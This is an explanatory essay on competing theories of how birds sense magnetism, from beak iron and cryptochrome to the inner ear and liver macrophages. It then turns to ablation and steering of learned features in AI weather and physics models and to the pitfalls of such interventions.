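Unlike light, a magnetic field passes through the whole body, so the receptor need not be near the surface. *Magnetoreception* (Nordmann, Hochstoeger and Keays, 2017) lists other obstacles to finding it. A changing magnetic field can induce a voltage in a recording electrode, which complicates recordings of nerve activity. The animals that navigate best by magnetism are often hard to keep in a laboratory, so few researchers have modified their genes. Independent replication has also been a major problem.

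In 1898 the ornithologist Fritz Braun rejected the idea of a magnetic sense in birds because people lack one. He compared people who theorised about it to members of a blind species theorising about light. Nimpf and Keays (2022), in *Myths in magnetosensation*, think the objection looks short-sighted today but agree that it points to a real difficulty in designing experiments.

### Iron in the beak

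Tiny crystals of magnetite, a magnetic iron oxide, steer some bacteria. An animal might have similar crystals attached to an ion channel, a pore that lets charged particles into a cell. As the crystals turned towards the magnetic field, they would pull the channel open or let it close, changing the cell's signal.

Researchers therefore looked for magnetite in birds. The first report, in 1979, located it between a pigeon's brain and skull, which seems an unlikely place for a sense organ, as *The magnetite-based receptors in the beak of birds* notes. Fleissner and colleagues later stained the skin of pigeons' upper beaks with Prussian blue, a dye that marks iron. They described six patches of iron-rich cells and concluded that all the cells were neurons containing magnetite.

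The location made sense, because the trigeminal nerve serves the beak and seems to carry magnetic information. Pigeons did worse at learning to respond to a magnetic field after experimenters cut one branch of this nerve. Reed warblers needed the nerve intact to correct their course after researchers moved them 1,000 kilometres east.

Treiber and colleagues, including Keays, tried to repeat the beak study in more than 200 pigeons and published their results in 2012. They found the iron-rich cells easily, but the number ranged from about 200 in some birds to more than 100,000 in others, which would be strange for a sense organ. They tested more than 2,500 cells for markers of neurons, and fewer than 0.1% had any. About 95% of the iron-rich cells had markers of immune cells. They were macrophages, which swallow debris, including worn-out red blood cells and the iron in them.

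The dye had correctly shown where the iron was, but many kinds of cell contain iron. A magnetite compass is physically possible, and the beak contained iron near a suitable nerve. Neither fact was evidence that the iron-rich cells detected anything.

The evidence about the nerve still stands. Researchers found no iron-rich cells at the nerve's endings in the beaks of blackcaps either, but *Prussian blue technique is prone to yield false negative results* argues that this doesn't count against a magnetic sense that uses the nerve, because the dye might miss small amounts of magnetite. The same branch of the nerve also serves the area around the eyes, so cutting it could disconnect a receptor outside the beak. Some magnetic behaviour may depend on the nerve, but that wouldn't show where the receptor is.

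### A protein that is too weak to be a compass needle

In a widely reported paper from around 2016, Qin and colleagues proposed a receptor much smaller than a magnetite crystal. They reported that a protein they named MagR joins with another protein, cryptochrome, to form a rod that acts as a compass needle. They also claimed that crystals of the complex turned when an external magnetic field turned.

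Any compass needle inside a cell has to withstand the random motion of heat. The energy with which a magnetic field holds a needle in line is

E = m × B

where m is the needle's magnetic moment (its strength as a magnet) and B is the strength of the field, about 50 microtesla for the Earth. The thermal energy that knocks the needle about is roughly k × T, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At a bird's body temperature of 42°C this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 315, or 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

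According to Nimpf and Keays, a typical bacterium has a chain of 17 magnetite crystals with a magnetic moment of 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ ampere square metres, so E is 2.1 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, about five times the thermal energy. Each crystal contains more than a million iron atoms, while the whole MagR complex contains 40. Even if the magnetic moments of all 40 pointed the same way, E for the complex would be only about 10⁻²⁵ joules.

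The ratio of the two energies, x = E ÷ kT, also determines how well a freely turning needle lines up with the field on average. This average alignment is coth x − 1/x, on a scale from 0% (none) to 100% (perfect).

| | Magnetic energy (joules) | Magnetic ÷ thermal energy | Average alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium's magnetite chain | 2.1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 5 | 80% |
| MagR complex, at best | 10⁻²⁵ | 0.00002 | 0.0008% |

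At body temperature the iron atoms would not all point the same way, so the MagR complex should do even worse. In *Physical limits to magnetogenetics*, Meister (2016) examined this claim and two reports of using magnetic fields to control cells. He found that all three fell short of what physics requires, by factors of 100,000 to 10 billion. Anikeeva and Jasanoff (2016) agreed in a commentary, *Problems on the back of an envelope*, that such claims contradict basic physics.

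Meister's argument rules out the proposed mechanism but not the observations, which he says must have entirely different causes if they are real. Nimpf and Keays suspect that magnetic particles from the laboratory had contaminated the crystals. They also report that when Keays's group used antibodies to pull the relevant form of cryptochrome, cryptochrome 4, out of pigeon tissue, MagR never came out with it. Some physicists still take the complex seriously. *Approaching the quantum limit of energy resolution in animal magnetoreception* (2024) includes it among the possible receptors but acknowledges that nobody understands how it would work.

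### Cryptochrome in the eye

At first sight, the same calculation seems to rule out cryptochrome on its own. The Earth's field changes the energy of an electron by less than a millionth of the thermal energy. But in the proposed mechanism the field doesn't have to turn anything against the motion of heat:

1. Blue light makes an electron jump from one part of the protein to another. This leaves two unpaired electrons, which chemists call a radical pair.
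2. Each electron has a property called spin. The pair switches back and forth between a state with opposite spins and one with parallel spins.
3. The magnetic field affects this switching, by an amount that depends on the angle between the field and the protein.
4. The two states lead to different chemical products, so the amount of each product depends on the angle.

The light supplies the energy. The spins can exchange so little energy with their surroundings that the pair may react before heat scrambles them, though Nimpf and Keays still count thermal noise as an unsolved problem. A radical pair also gives the same products when the field is exactly reversed, which fits the robin's inclination compass.

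Several kinds of evidence support a mechanism like this one. Migratory birds can orient under blue or green light but not under red. Weak radio-frequency fields, which should disturb the spins, disrupt magnetic orientation in several species. In 2021 Xu and colleagues showed that cryptochrome 4 from a migratory songbird forms radical pairs that respond to magnetic fields. However, experiments of this kind used fields of about 30 millitesla, or 600 times as strong as the Earth's. Genetic studies had also linked cryptochrome to magnetic behaviour in insects, but that evidence is weaker now that the fruit-fly results have failed to replicate.

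Nimpf and Keays call cryptochrome 4 the best candidate for the magnetic receptor in birds, but they also describe problems with it. The form of the protein that starts the reaction absorbs light only up to about 500 nanometres, whereas birds can orient in green light at 565 nanometres. Every type of cell in the retina contains cryptochrome 4, so it is unclear which type would be the receptor and how a bird would tell a magnetic signal from a visual one.

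### Cluster N

Some of the best evidence that a particular structure is necessary for magnetic orientation comes from Cluster N, a region of the forebrain that receives signals from the retina. When researchers chemically destroyed Cluster N in robins, the birds could no longer orient by the magnetic field. They could still orient by the stars, so the damage had not blinded them or removed their urge to migrate.

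This control shows that the result is specific to the magnetic compass, but Cluster N is several steps away from any receptor in the eye. It may process the magnetic signal, or combine that signal with something else the compass needs. The result also comes from a single study, as Brodbeck, Muheim and colleagues point out in *Brain activity in Cluster N and the hippocampus in non-migratory zebra finches* (2026).

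Brodbeck and colleagues looked for a response in Cluster N. They trained 23 zebra finches to find food in a cross-shaped maze by the direction of a magnetic field. In the final test, one group had a steady field, another had a field that swept round every three seconds, and a third had a vertical field, which gives no direction. The researchers then counted cells containing Zenk, a protein that nerve cells make after being active. Cluster N was active in all three groups, with no detectable difference between them.

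Cluster N may still respond to the magnetic field despite this result. The birds in the steady field did not orient significantly in the final test (p = 0.06), so they may not have been using their compass at the time. The light was also 10 to 20 times brighter than in other studies of Cluster N, which is most active in dim light.

Counting active cells may be the wrong test. Receptors that use radical pairs would signal whenever there is light, whichever way the field points. Changing the field's direction could therefore alter which cells are most active without changing how many are active. Keary and Bischof (2012), in *Activation Changes in Zebra Finch (Taeniopygia guttata) Brain Areas*, did find that a rotating field increased activity in part of the hippocampus, a region involved in navigation.

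Searches for single cells in the visual system that respond to magnetism have had mixed results. Semm and Demaine had described such cells in the pigeon's optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain. *Extracellular recordings reveal absence of magneto sensitive units* reports essentially no such cells in recordings from 91 sites in the same area in 24 pigeons.

### The inner ear

The French naturalist Camille Viguier suggested in 1882 that animals detect magnetism with the inner ear, which also senses balance and movement. Wu and Dickman (2012), in *Neural Correlates of a Magnetic Sense*, recorded neural activity in the vestibular nuclei, the part of the brainstem that receives signals from the balance organs. They used seven awake pigeons in total darkness, with their heads held still. Coils cancelled the Earth's field and produced an artificial one that the experimenters could turn in any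 direction.

Of 329 cells, 53 responded to the field. A typical responsive cell fired fastest when the field pointed in one direction and slowest when it pointed the opposite way, so these cells encode polarity as well as the slope of the field lines. Wu and Dickman tested nine cells at different field strengths. The cells responded weakly at 20 microtesla, more strongly at 50 and most strongly at 100, with no further increase at 150. The cells are therefore sensitive across the range of the Earth's field.

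Wu and Dickman also compared clockwise with anticlockwise rotation. This is a useful check on the electrode, because the voltage that a rotating field induces in a wire reverses when the rotation does. In 47 of the 53 cells, though, the preferred direction of the field was the same for both rotations.

In 2019 Simon Nimpf and colleagues revived Viguier's idea with a detailed mechanism, in *A Putative Mechanism for Magnetoreception by Electromagnetic Induction*. The inner ear contains three semicircular canals, loops of salty fluid roughly at right angles to one another. When a pigeon turns its head, the amount of magnetic field passing through each loop can change, which induces a voltage in the fluid. Cells in the pigeon's inner ear contain a sensitive calcium channel like the one sharks and skates use to detect electric fields, so these cells might detect the voltage too.

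A canal could keep magnetic signals separate from movement signals. If the head rotates in the plane of a canal, the fluid lags behind and the ear senses movement, but the magnetic field through the canal stays the same. If the head turns about an axis lying in that plane, the field through the canal changes but the fluid doesn't flow.

### A search of the whole brain

Most earlier researchers had looked where their favoured mechanism suggested. In *A global screen for magnetically induced neuronal activity in the pigeon brain* (2026; first online November 2025), Nordmann, Balay and colleagues searched the whole brain instead. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Pigeons Rely on the Earth's Magnetic Field to Navigate*, they put 13 pigeons one at a time in a rotating magnetic field for a little over an hour. They then made the brains transparent, used a microscope to map cells containing a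 marker of recent activity, and compared the result with birds that had not been in the rotating field.

The vestibular nuclei and part of the mesopallium, an area of the forebrain, stood out, and both also responded in the dark. Nordmann and colleagues then examined the inner ears of three more pigeons and found specialised cells with the molecular parts needed to detect an induced voltage.

The search turned up a forebrain area that a study of the eye or the beak would have missed. It was not fully unbiased, because it could not find a receptor outside the brain and could have missed a region whose total activity stays constant while the pattern changes, as Cluster N's might. The experiment in the dark showed only that this particular activity doesn't need light, although Smithsonian magazine wrote that it ruled out light-sensitive proteins. In LMU's *An electric discovery* (2025), Keays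 says he expects that there is a "dark compass" in the inner ear as well as a light-dependent one in the visual system.

These studies show a response to magnetic fields, but they don't show that pigeons need the inner-ear cells to navigate, because nobody removed the cells and tested whether the birds could still find their way. The neuroscientist Ulrich Mueller, who was not involved, called for an experiment that switches off the gene for the proposed receptor protein.

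### Twelve billionths of a volt

The induction mechanism has a serious physical problem. Kattnig (2026), in *Signals too small to sense*, calculated the voltage under generous assumptions. For a circular loop turning in a magnetic field, the largest voltage is

V = area × field × turning rate

A canal 5 millimetres across has an area of about 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ square metres. The field is 50 × 10⁻⁶ tesla, and the fastest head turn reported for a pigeon in flight is 700° a second, or 12.2 radians a second. Multiplying the area, the field and the turning rate in radians gives 12 nanovolts.

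Supporters of induction had calculated a similar signal and noted that some fish can detect electric fields that weak. But sharks and rays do so with jelly-filled canals up to about 10 centimetres long, whose walls prevent current from leaking out. The pigeon's canal is much smaller, and the heat in its fluid produces random voltages. By Kattnig's figures, this noise is about 1,200 nanovolts, a hundred times the signal, even when counting only fluctuations slower than 1,000 a second.

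A bird could in principle average out the noise, but this takes time. Kattnig calculated that the canal could supply at most 0.15 bits of information a second, whereas a compass accurate to 5° would need more than 560. A bird might manage with a coarser and slower compass, but even choosing among eight directions takes three bits, which would require at least 20 seconds of continuous head-turning at top speed. The calculation assumes that the jelly-like barrier in the canal is a perfect insulator. If the barrier conducts as well as the fluid, as evidence from other species suggests, the voltage disappears.

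Wu and Dickman's recordings don't fit simple induction either. A receptor for induced voltage should respond oppositely to clockwise and anticlockwise rotation at the same field direction, but most of the cells they recorded responded identically to both. They thought a magnetic particle was a more likely source, although later processing could perhaps convert an induced-voltage signal into this pattern.

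Kattnig accepts that the pigeon's vestibular system responds to magnetic fields and disputes only the explanation. The experiments used a field of 150 microtesla, about three times as strong as the Earth's. He warns that electronic equipment can add radio-frequency fields. A field of 1 nanotesla at 10 megahertz would induce more than 100 times as much voltage in the canal as the head turn does.

This possibility also weakens the evidence for cryptochrome, because radio waves might disrupt a bird's compass by disturbing its inner ear rather than radical pairs in its eye. Kattnig's suggestion is speculative, since cell membranes filter out most rapid changes in voltage, but the radio experiments alone can't exclude it.

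### The liver

In May 2026, Lisowski and colleagues in Germany proposed a receptor that almost nobody had considered. In *Homing pigeon navigation relies on superparamagnetic macrophages under overcast conditions*, they concluded that pigeons sense magnetic direction with macrophages in the liver. Treiber and colleagues had found the same type of immune cell in the beak.

The researchers first measured the magnetism of several organs. The liver gave a clear signal and the spleen a weaker one. These signals came from macrophages, which store their iron in the protein ferritin. This iron is *superparamagnetic*: its particles are too small to stay magnetised by themselves but line up easily in a strong external field. Some of the macrophages lay within about two thousandths of a millimetre of nerve fibres.

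Simanaitis (2026), in *Pigeon Nav Part 2*, quotes the design of the main experiment. Lisowski and colleagues trained 34 pigeons to fly home individually along a 19-kilometre route. After ten successful flights, they waited for a forecast of complete cloud cover and assigned the birds to two groups at random. They injected 18 birds with clodronate in tiny fatty capsules, which kill the macrophages that swallow them. The other 16 received control capsules. About a day later, the researchers released the birds one at a time and tracked them by satellite.

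All 16 control birds were home within 70 minutes. The 18 treated birds flew off in random directions, and none returned that day. Treated birds homed normally when the sun was visible.

The results are too clear for chance to be a serious explanation. Treated birds still flew home in sunshine, so the drug had not made them too ill to fly the distance, unwilling to go home or unable to remember where it was.

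The sunshine control doesn't rule out another effect of the drug that matters only under cloud, when pigeons might need to be calmer or more persistent. In Scientific American's *A new study says homing pigeon livers act like compasses*, the neuroscientist Pascal Malkemper wondered whether the drug had agitated the birds. He was surprised that they got lost at all, because pigeons also navigate by sight and smell, and usually use magnetism only as a last resort. The geobiologist Joe Kirschvink objected that "on sunny days many motivational things are different".

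The drug could also have impaired another ability that pigeons rely on when they can't see the sun, such as smell or recognising landmarks in poor light. And in birds that stayed away until the sky cleared, some side effects might have worn off by then.

Liu, Fang and Sankowski (2026) point out in *An iron compass in the liver* that clodronate kills macrophages throughout the body, so the experiment doesn't single out the liver. Clodronate can also affect neutrophils, another type of immune cell. Lisowski and colleagues checked the bird equivalent of neutrophils and found no iron, so those cells are unlikely to be magnetic receptors, but harming them could still have affected the birds in some other way.

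Most importantly, both groups flew through the same magnetic field. The sun was hidden and landmarks were hard to see, so the researchers inferred that the treated birds had lost a magnetic sense. Kalmijn distrusted this kind of argument by elimination, so he replaced his plaice with electrodes. An equivalent test would be to fit pigeons with small coils that alter the magnetic field around their bodies. Under cloud, switching on the coils should change the course of untreated birds but not of treated ones.

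### From iron to nerve

Even if the macrophages are necessary, they may not be the receptor, just as the doorbell's battery is necessary but doesn't detect anything. Macrophages recycle the body's iron and fight infection, so a pigeon without them differs from a normal pigeon in many ways.

To be the receptor, the cells would have to respond to the Earth's field and pass a signal to the nerves. Lisowski and colleagues suggest that the particles in ferritin reinforce one another's magnetism. According to Physics World's *Pigeons' immune system can sense Earth's magnetic field, study suggests*, pigeons often circle after release, which might give the particles time to line up. Liu and colleagues say this idea still needs a quantitative model.

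Earlier calculations aren't encouraging. *Possible magneto-mechanical and magneto-thermal mechanisms of ion channel activation in magnetogenetics* describes ways in which magnetic effects on ferritin could match thermal energy, but only in laboratory fields of 0.1 to 2 tesla, which are 2,000 to 40,000 times as strong as the Earth's. A large group of cells might be more sensitive than a single ferritin particle, but nobody has shown by how much.

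The group's members accept that their account is incomplete. "There are many gaps in the chain of arguments," Christian Kurts, one of the senior researchers, told National Geographic in *How do pigeons sense Earth's magnetic field?* (2026). Among outside researchers, the sensory ecologist Catherine Lohmann called the findings "mind-blowing", according to Smithsonian magazine's *How Do Pigeons Find Their Way Home?*, while Kirschvink was surprised that the paper had passed review. In October 2026 Liu and colleagues were still calling for independent replication.

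### Could several of them be right?

None of the candidates yet has convincing evidence of response, necessity and being the receptor together.

| Candidate | Best evidence | Best objection | A useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron-rich cells in the beak | Cutting a nerve that serves the beak impairs some magnetic behaviour | The cells are macrophages, not neurons | Trace which endings of the nerve respond to magnetic fields |
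| MagR | Crystals of the complex reportedly turned with a magnetic field | Its magnetic energy is at least 40,000 times too small | Repeat the work with strict controls for contamination |
| Cryptochrome 4 | Orientation depends on the colour of light and fails in radio-frequency fields | Nobody knows which cells would detect the field, or how they would separate it from light | Remove the gene and test the magnetic and star compasses |
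| Inner ear | Magnetic fields activate the vestibular nuclei in the dark | The induced voltage is far below the noise | Disable the proposed receptor cells and test navigation |
| Liver macrophages | Pigeons without macrophages got lost under cloud | The drug acts on the whole body, and no signal to the brain is known | Alter the magnetic field around treated and untreated birds |

Evolution may have produced more than one magnetic receptor, even within a single species, as Nordmann and colleagues noted in 2017. The loggerhead turtles may be an example, since radio waves disrupted their compass but not their magnetic map. Thorsten Ritz, a biophysicist whose work supports a receptor in the eye, told National Geographic that he was "fully in the 'both can be true' camp" about a receptor in the liver.

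The claims are harder to combine for pigeons, though. The treated birds flew in daylight, so a compass in the eye that depends on light should have worked, and so should one in the inner ear, which needs no light. Yet the birds scattered at random. Perhaps pigeons can't use either signal without the macrophages, or don't rely on those signals for homing. The drug may have disrupted all of their magnetic senses, or left them intact and disrupted something else. Or pigeons may have no working compass in the eye or the ear.

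When an animal has several ways to navigate, a removal that has no effect is also harder to interpret. If Lisowski and colleagues had released their pigeons only in sunshine, they would have found no sign that macrophages matter for homing. Similarly, a pigeon that still homes after losing its inner-ear cells might be using its eyes or its liver. Experimenters would have to disable the candidate receptors separately and in combination, with the sun hidden each time, and alter the magnetic field to check that the birds were using it.

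## Causal role in AI models: ablation and steering

The drug in the pigeon experiment killed macrophages throughout the body, so the result couldn't be attributed to the liver. An experimenter with full access to an AI model can set a single feature to zero, leave the rest of that layer unchanged, and rerun the model on the same input. Learned weather models are a good test of how much this precision helps, because nobody perceives their inputs as a whole, but meteorologists know how pressure, wind and temperature should behave together. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) notes that few researchers have yet studied the internals of weather models in this way.

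### A feature for tropical cyclones

GraphCast first converts the weather on its latitude and longitude grid into activity on a coarser mesh of 40,962 nodes. Its designers built the mesh from an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, by dividing every triangle into four, six times in a row. They kept the links from every stage, so the original nodes have long-distance links as well as short ones. Each node holds 512 numbers, which GraphCast updates in each of 16 layers using the numbers at linked nodes. A last step turns the result back into weather.

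MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the eighth layer of the weather model GraphCast. The autoencoder has 4,096 features, at most 32 of which can be active at one node. They collected the layer's activations by running GraphCast on 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a physics-based model with observations.

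Many of the features followed the time of day or the season. One was active over deserts in the early morning. Two others tracked the extent of sea ice, one in the Arctic and one in the Antarctic, although GraphCast receives no data on sea ice and doesn't predict it. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from the weather. They acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation, and much else near the poles changes with the seasons. Daily and yearly cycles alone are weak evidence of learning, because features from an untrained GraphCast with random settings had them too.

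They looked for storm features using maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air. The best cyclone feature had an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. The advantage was much smaller for atmospheric rivers, where one neuron reached 0.30. They found no good feature for blocking, in which high-pressure systems stall and often bring heatwaves.

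They then ran ten-day forecasts of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021, multiplying the cyclone feature's activity by a fixed factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every six-hour step. Higher factors gave stronger winds and lower pressure at the storm's centre. At 1.5 the storm intensified until its values were physically impossible. At the other settings it kept roughly to its usual path and died out over land.

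MacMillan and Ouellette also checked the altered storms against physics. Around the eye of a hurricane, the inward push of the pressure difference roughly balances the effects of rotation, so one can calculate the wind from the pressure. At moderate settings, the calculated winds still matched the forecast ones, so the feature changes the storm as a whole, not just one variable. But the researchers note that this agreement might reflect how well GraphCast's later layers repair a disturbed state more than what the feature represents. They report no matching test on an unrelated feature, so we can't tell from the experiment how many of the other 4,095 features would also have changed Ida.

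### Turning the weather around the model

Some of the features traced GraphCast's mesh instead of anything in the atmosphere. Gu and Last (2026) devised a test to identify them in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, using the same sparse autoencoder. They shifted the input weather east or west by a fixed angle and ran the model again. A feature that responds to a storm should move with the storm, while a feature tied to the mesh should stay at the same nodes.

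The Wiltschkos used the same logic when they turned magnetic north around a caged robin. If the robin turns with the magnetic field, it is following the field, but if it keeps facing the same wall, it is following something in the room. GraphCast's mesh corresponds to the room, so a feature that stays fixed to the mesh when the input weather shifts is following the mesh rather than the weather.

Gu and Last compared each feature's activity after the shift with two versions of its original pattern, one left in place and one moved with the weather. The score is the correlation with the unmoved version minus the correlation with the moved one. With invented numbers, a mesh feature might score 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and a storm feature 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. They used five angles from 45° to 270°, and skipped an angle if the shift would have left the feature's pattern looking the same. They called a feature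 *grid-locked* if it scored at least 0.5 at every angle tested, and six features did.

Next they set grid-locked features to zero throughout 48-hour forecasts from six starting dates in 2020 and measured the error in the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (hPa), about half its value at sea level. Removing one of the features raised the global error by 1.5 metres, or 19%, although this feature matches no known atmospheric quantity. Removing a feature tied to land, with similar coverage, added almost no error. An auditor who tested only features with meteorological names would have missed one that the forecast depends on heavily. That feature was an extreme case, and many other grid-locked features had smaller effects, especially those active at fewer nodes.

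It is unclear what the feature does. Gu and Last suggest that grid-locked features might carry information between distant regions. If so, removing one should weaken the distant effects of changing a storm feature. In a preliminary test, removing a grid-locked feature made almost no difference to those effects.

The feature may instead be necessary as the doorbell's battery is. Activity that appears at the same nodes whatever the weather carries little information about the weather, but removing it could still raise the error because the later layers were trained with it present. One could test this by replacing the feature's activity at each node with its long-term average there. If the error stayed low, the later layers would need only the steady background, not any information the feature carries.

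### Weakening storms

GraphCast tends to underestimate how fast tropical cyclones intensify. Gu and Last looked for features associated with two processes that drive intensification. One feature was active where air was rising unusually strongly, which they labelled convection. The other was active where air at low levels was rotating, a property called vorticity. They changed each feature's activity with the formula

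f′ = f + (α − 1) × max(f − f_normal, 0)

Here f is the feature's activity, f_normal is its typical activity at that place and time of year without a storm, and α sets the strength of the intervention. If f is 5 and f_normal is 2, the excess is 3. Setting α to 2.5 adds 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, which raises f to 9.5. Setting α to 0 removes the excess and lowers f to 2, and setting it to 1 leaves f unchanged.

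They applied this to four-day forecasts for seven cyclones that intensified rapidly, at every forecast step and within 1,500 kilometres of each storm's starting position. As a cyclone intensifies, the pressure at its centre falls. Removing the convection feature's excess reduced this fall by a median of 2.5 hPa, and removing the vorticity feature's excess reduced it by 3.0 hPa.

Gu and Last used two controls to test whether any edit to the storm would have weakened it. In one, they pushed the model's activity by the same amount in random directions. Random pushes can put a model into unnatural states, so the other control used real features that fire about as often worldwide as the convection features but are not associated with the storm. Removing the excess from these features reduced the fall in pressure by less than 0.1 hPa.

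This comparison is weakened by the much smaller size of the control edits. The formula scales only activity above the normal level, and inside the storm the control features were only about 2% as active as the convection features. If only the size of an edit mattered, we would expect about 2% of 2.5 hPa, or 0.05 hPa, which fits the result equally well. Edits of matching size in random directions could test whether size alone explains the difference, but Gu and Last ran them only for a group of three convection features and don't show the outcome.

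### Strengthening storms, with and without hindsight

If GraphCast's storms are too weak, amplifying these features might correct them. Gu and Last tried values of α up to 3 and compared each storm's central pressure with ERA5. At the best setting for each storm, amplifying the convection feature cut the error by a median of 51%, and amplifying the vorticity feature cut it by 42%.

A forecaster could not have known those settings in advance. For the convection feature, an α of 3 cut the error for Hurricane Michael from 6.4 to 1.6 hPa but raised it for Typhoon Haishen from 4.9 to 16.1 hPa. Gu and Last therefore repeated the comparison, choosing each storm's setting from the results for the other six. They also tried a standard bias correction, which adds the average shortfall in the other six forecasts to the predicted pressure without changing the model.

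| Median error over seven storms (hPa) | Best setting for each storm | Setting chosen from the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Convection feature amplified | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Vorticity feature amplified | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Bias correction | not applicable | 2.3 |

The unmodified forecasts had a median error of about 6.4 hPa. Without hindsight, amplifying the convection feature made the median error slightly worse. Amplifying the vorticity feature still reduced the error, because an α of 3 suited nearly every storm. The simple bias correction reduced it slightly more, but it changes only the reported pressure, whereas amplifying a feature also changes the rest of the forecast storm.

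The convection features did better on five Southern Hemisphere storms. Amplifying all three at a fixed α of 2 reduced the error in four storms, by 5% to 70%, and increased it by 9% in the fifth. These results are encouraging, but even twelve storms are too few to show that a setting will work on the next storm.

ERA5 is also a poor record of how strong these storms were. Its resolution is coarse, and its central pressures for the seven storms were more than 40 hPa too high. A forecast with a central pressure 16 hPa below ERA5's may therefore still be weaker than the real typhoon. This matters more for any claim that the forecast improved than for the claim that it depends on the features.

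### A heatwave and polluted air

In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) steered a different weather model, SONNY. One feature was most active over western Europe during the heatwave of June 2019. Adding its direction to the model's activity raised the forecast temperature by up to 1.4°C on average over Europe, and by more than 3°C in parts of France and Iberia, with little change elsewhere. The warming was almost exactly proportional to the amount added.

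The location of the warming is evidence for the label. The proportionality is much weaker evidence, because Cheon edited the last full-width block of the model. So little computation remains after that block that small edits in many directions might have proportional effects. Cheon tested one event and reports no control direction.

Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues studied a version of Microsoft's Aurora that forecasts air pollution (*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry*, 2026). They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the model's 48 blocks and ranked all the features by the largest share of activity each accounted for in any local patch. They then set each of the top ten features to zero and compared the resulting 12-hour forecasts with the originals.

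Removing the top feature changed surface ozone by an average of 0.84 parts per billion and by up to 24 in individual grid cells. Nitrogen dioxide changed by up to 57. So the forecast depends on the feature, but the changes didn't resemble any chemical process. All the pollutants changed at once, and the ozone map had sharp edges along coasts and alternating rises and falls over the ocean. Hu and colleagues report no matched control. They had picked features that account for a large share of the activity, so removing them was likely to change the forecast.

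Changing the input gave results that were easier to interpret. Nitric oxide destroys ozone, so adding nitrogen oxides to the air should often lower ozone in the short term. When Hu and colleagues added 5 parts per billion each of nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide everywhere in the input, Aurora's predicted ozone fell in 89% of surface cells within 12 hours. In some cells it fell below zero, which is impossible. Aurora has evidently learned that nitrogen oxides and ozone are related, but not that a concentration can't be negative. An auditor could establish both facts without examining the model's internals.

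### Swirls in a physics model

Walrus is a large model trained on simulations of fluids, plasmas and other physical systems. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) tried to find its features for a simple case, where layers of fluid slide past each other and curl into vortices. Their sparse autoencoder had 22,528 features, too many to inspect individually, so they ranked the features by how closely each one's total activity followed *enstrophy*, a measure of total swirling, over a simulation.

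The best feature had a correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy, but about 10% of the features passed the significance test (6% by a count in the appendix). So many may have passed partly because the researchers set the threshold by shuffling the enstrophy values in time. Enstrophy changes smoothly during a simulation, so any feature whose activity drifts steadily could pass even if it is unrelated to swirling.

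Maps of the top features were inconclusive. One feature was active in the same bands of fluid early in two simulations, but the resemblance disappeared as the flow developed. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald couldn't tell whether Walrus, the autoencoder or their ranking was at fault. They didn't intervene on the features, so they also don't know whether any of them affects the predictions.

Earlier work on the same model had gone much better. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) averaged Walrus's activity over simulations with vortices, subtracted the average for smooth flows, and used the difference as a steering direction. This didn't require a sparse autoencoder. Subtracting the direction during a prediction made vortices disappear.

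That result alone could have been misleading, because Walrus predicts how the fluid will change from one moment to the next, and an edit that merely suppressed change would leave the fluid in its smooth starting state. Fear and colleagues therefore added the direction to a smooth flow, and vortices formed. A small amount was enough when the flow was already close to forming them. Otherwise it took a large amount, which badly distorted the pressure and velocity.

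The two studies' findings are compatible. Information about swirling could be spread over many features, none of which tracks it reliably, while a single direction captures their combined effect. The studies also examined different layers, one in the middle of the model and the other at the end.

### States a model never enters

An intervention is meant to show how a model normally works, but the edited activity may be unlike anything the model produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Suppose a model's natural activity consists of pairs of numbers that lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

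An intervention can push a model's activity out of its normal range. This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but it may activate a pathway that the model never normally uses and that happens to produce the expected result. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers could detect this. They gave four language models extra pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt but could switch on when an intervention pushed the activity out of its normal range. They then made 1.4 million interventions and switched the added pathways off to tell which interventions had succeeded only because of them.

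On a task about "he" and "she", edits that succeeded through an added pathway tended to lie closer to the model's natural activity than other successful edits did, so distance from natural activity was not a useful warning sign. A better test was to hold the later units within the ranges they have when the model gives the same answer without an edit, and measure how much of the effect remained. This worked well when the added pathway drove individual units out of range, but it often failed when each unit stayed in range and only the combination of values was unusual.

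In unmodified versions of three of the models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range units. In the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one type of intervention on one task. The problem may be rare, but an auditor can't assume so for a new model. An auditor could run the same test on GraphCast by holding its later units within the ranges they have during real hurricanes and checking whether amplifying the vorticity feature still deepens the storm.

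Lesions in animals raise the same problem. A robin without Cluster N has a brain unlike any healthy robin's, and its failure to orient by the magnetic field might reflect disruption elsewhere. Biologists can't hold every other nerve cell within its normal range, so they rely on comparisons, such as checking that the robin can still orient by the stars.

### Backup routes and counterweights

Removing a part can also understate its contribution, because other parts make up for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one layer of a language model, a later layer often increased its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example of how to measure this. If a part contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct answer, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, other parts have made up 0.3. Removal can instead overstate a part's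 contribution when later parts work worse without it, which might explain some of the 19% rise in GraphCast's error.

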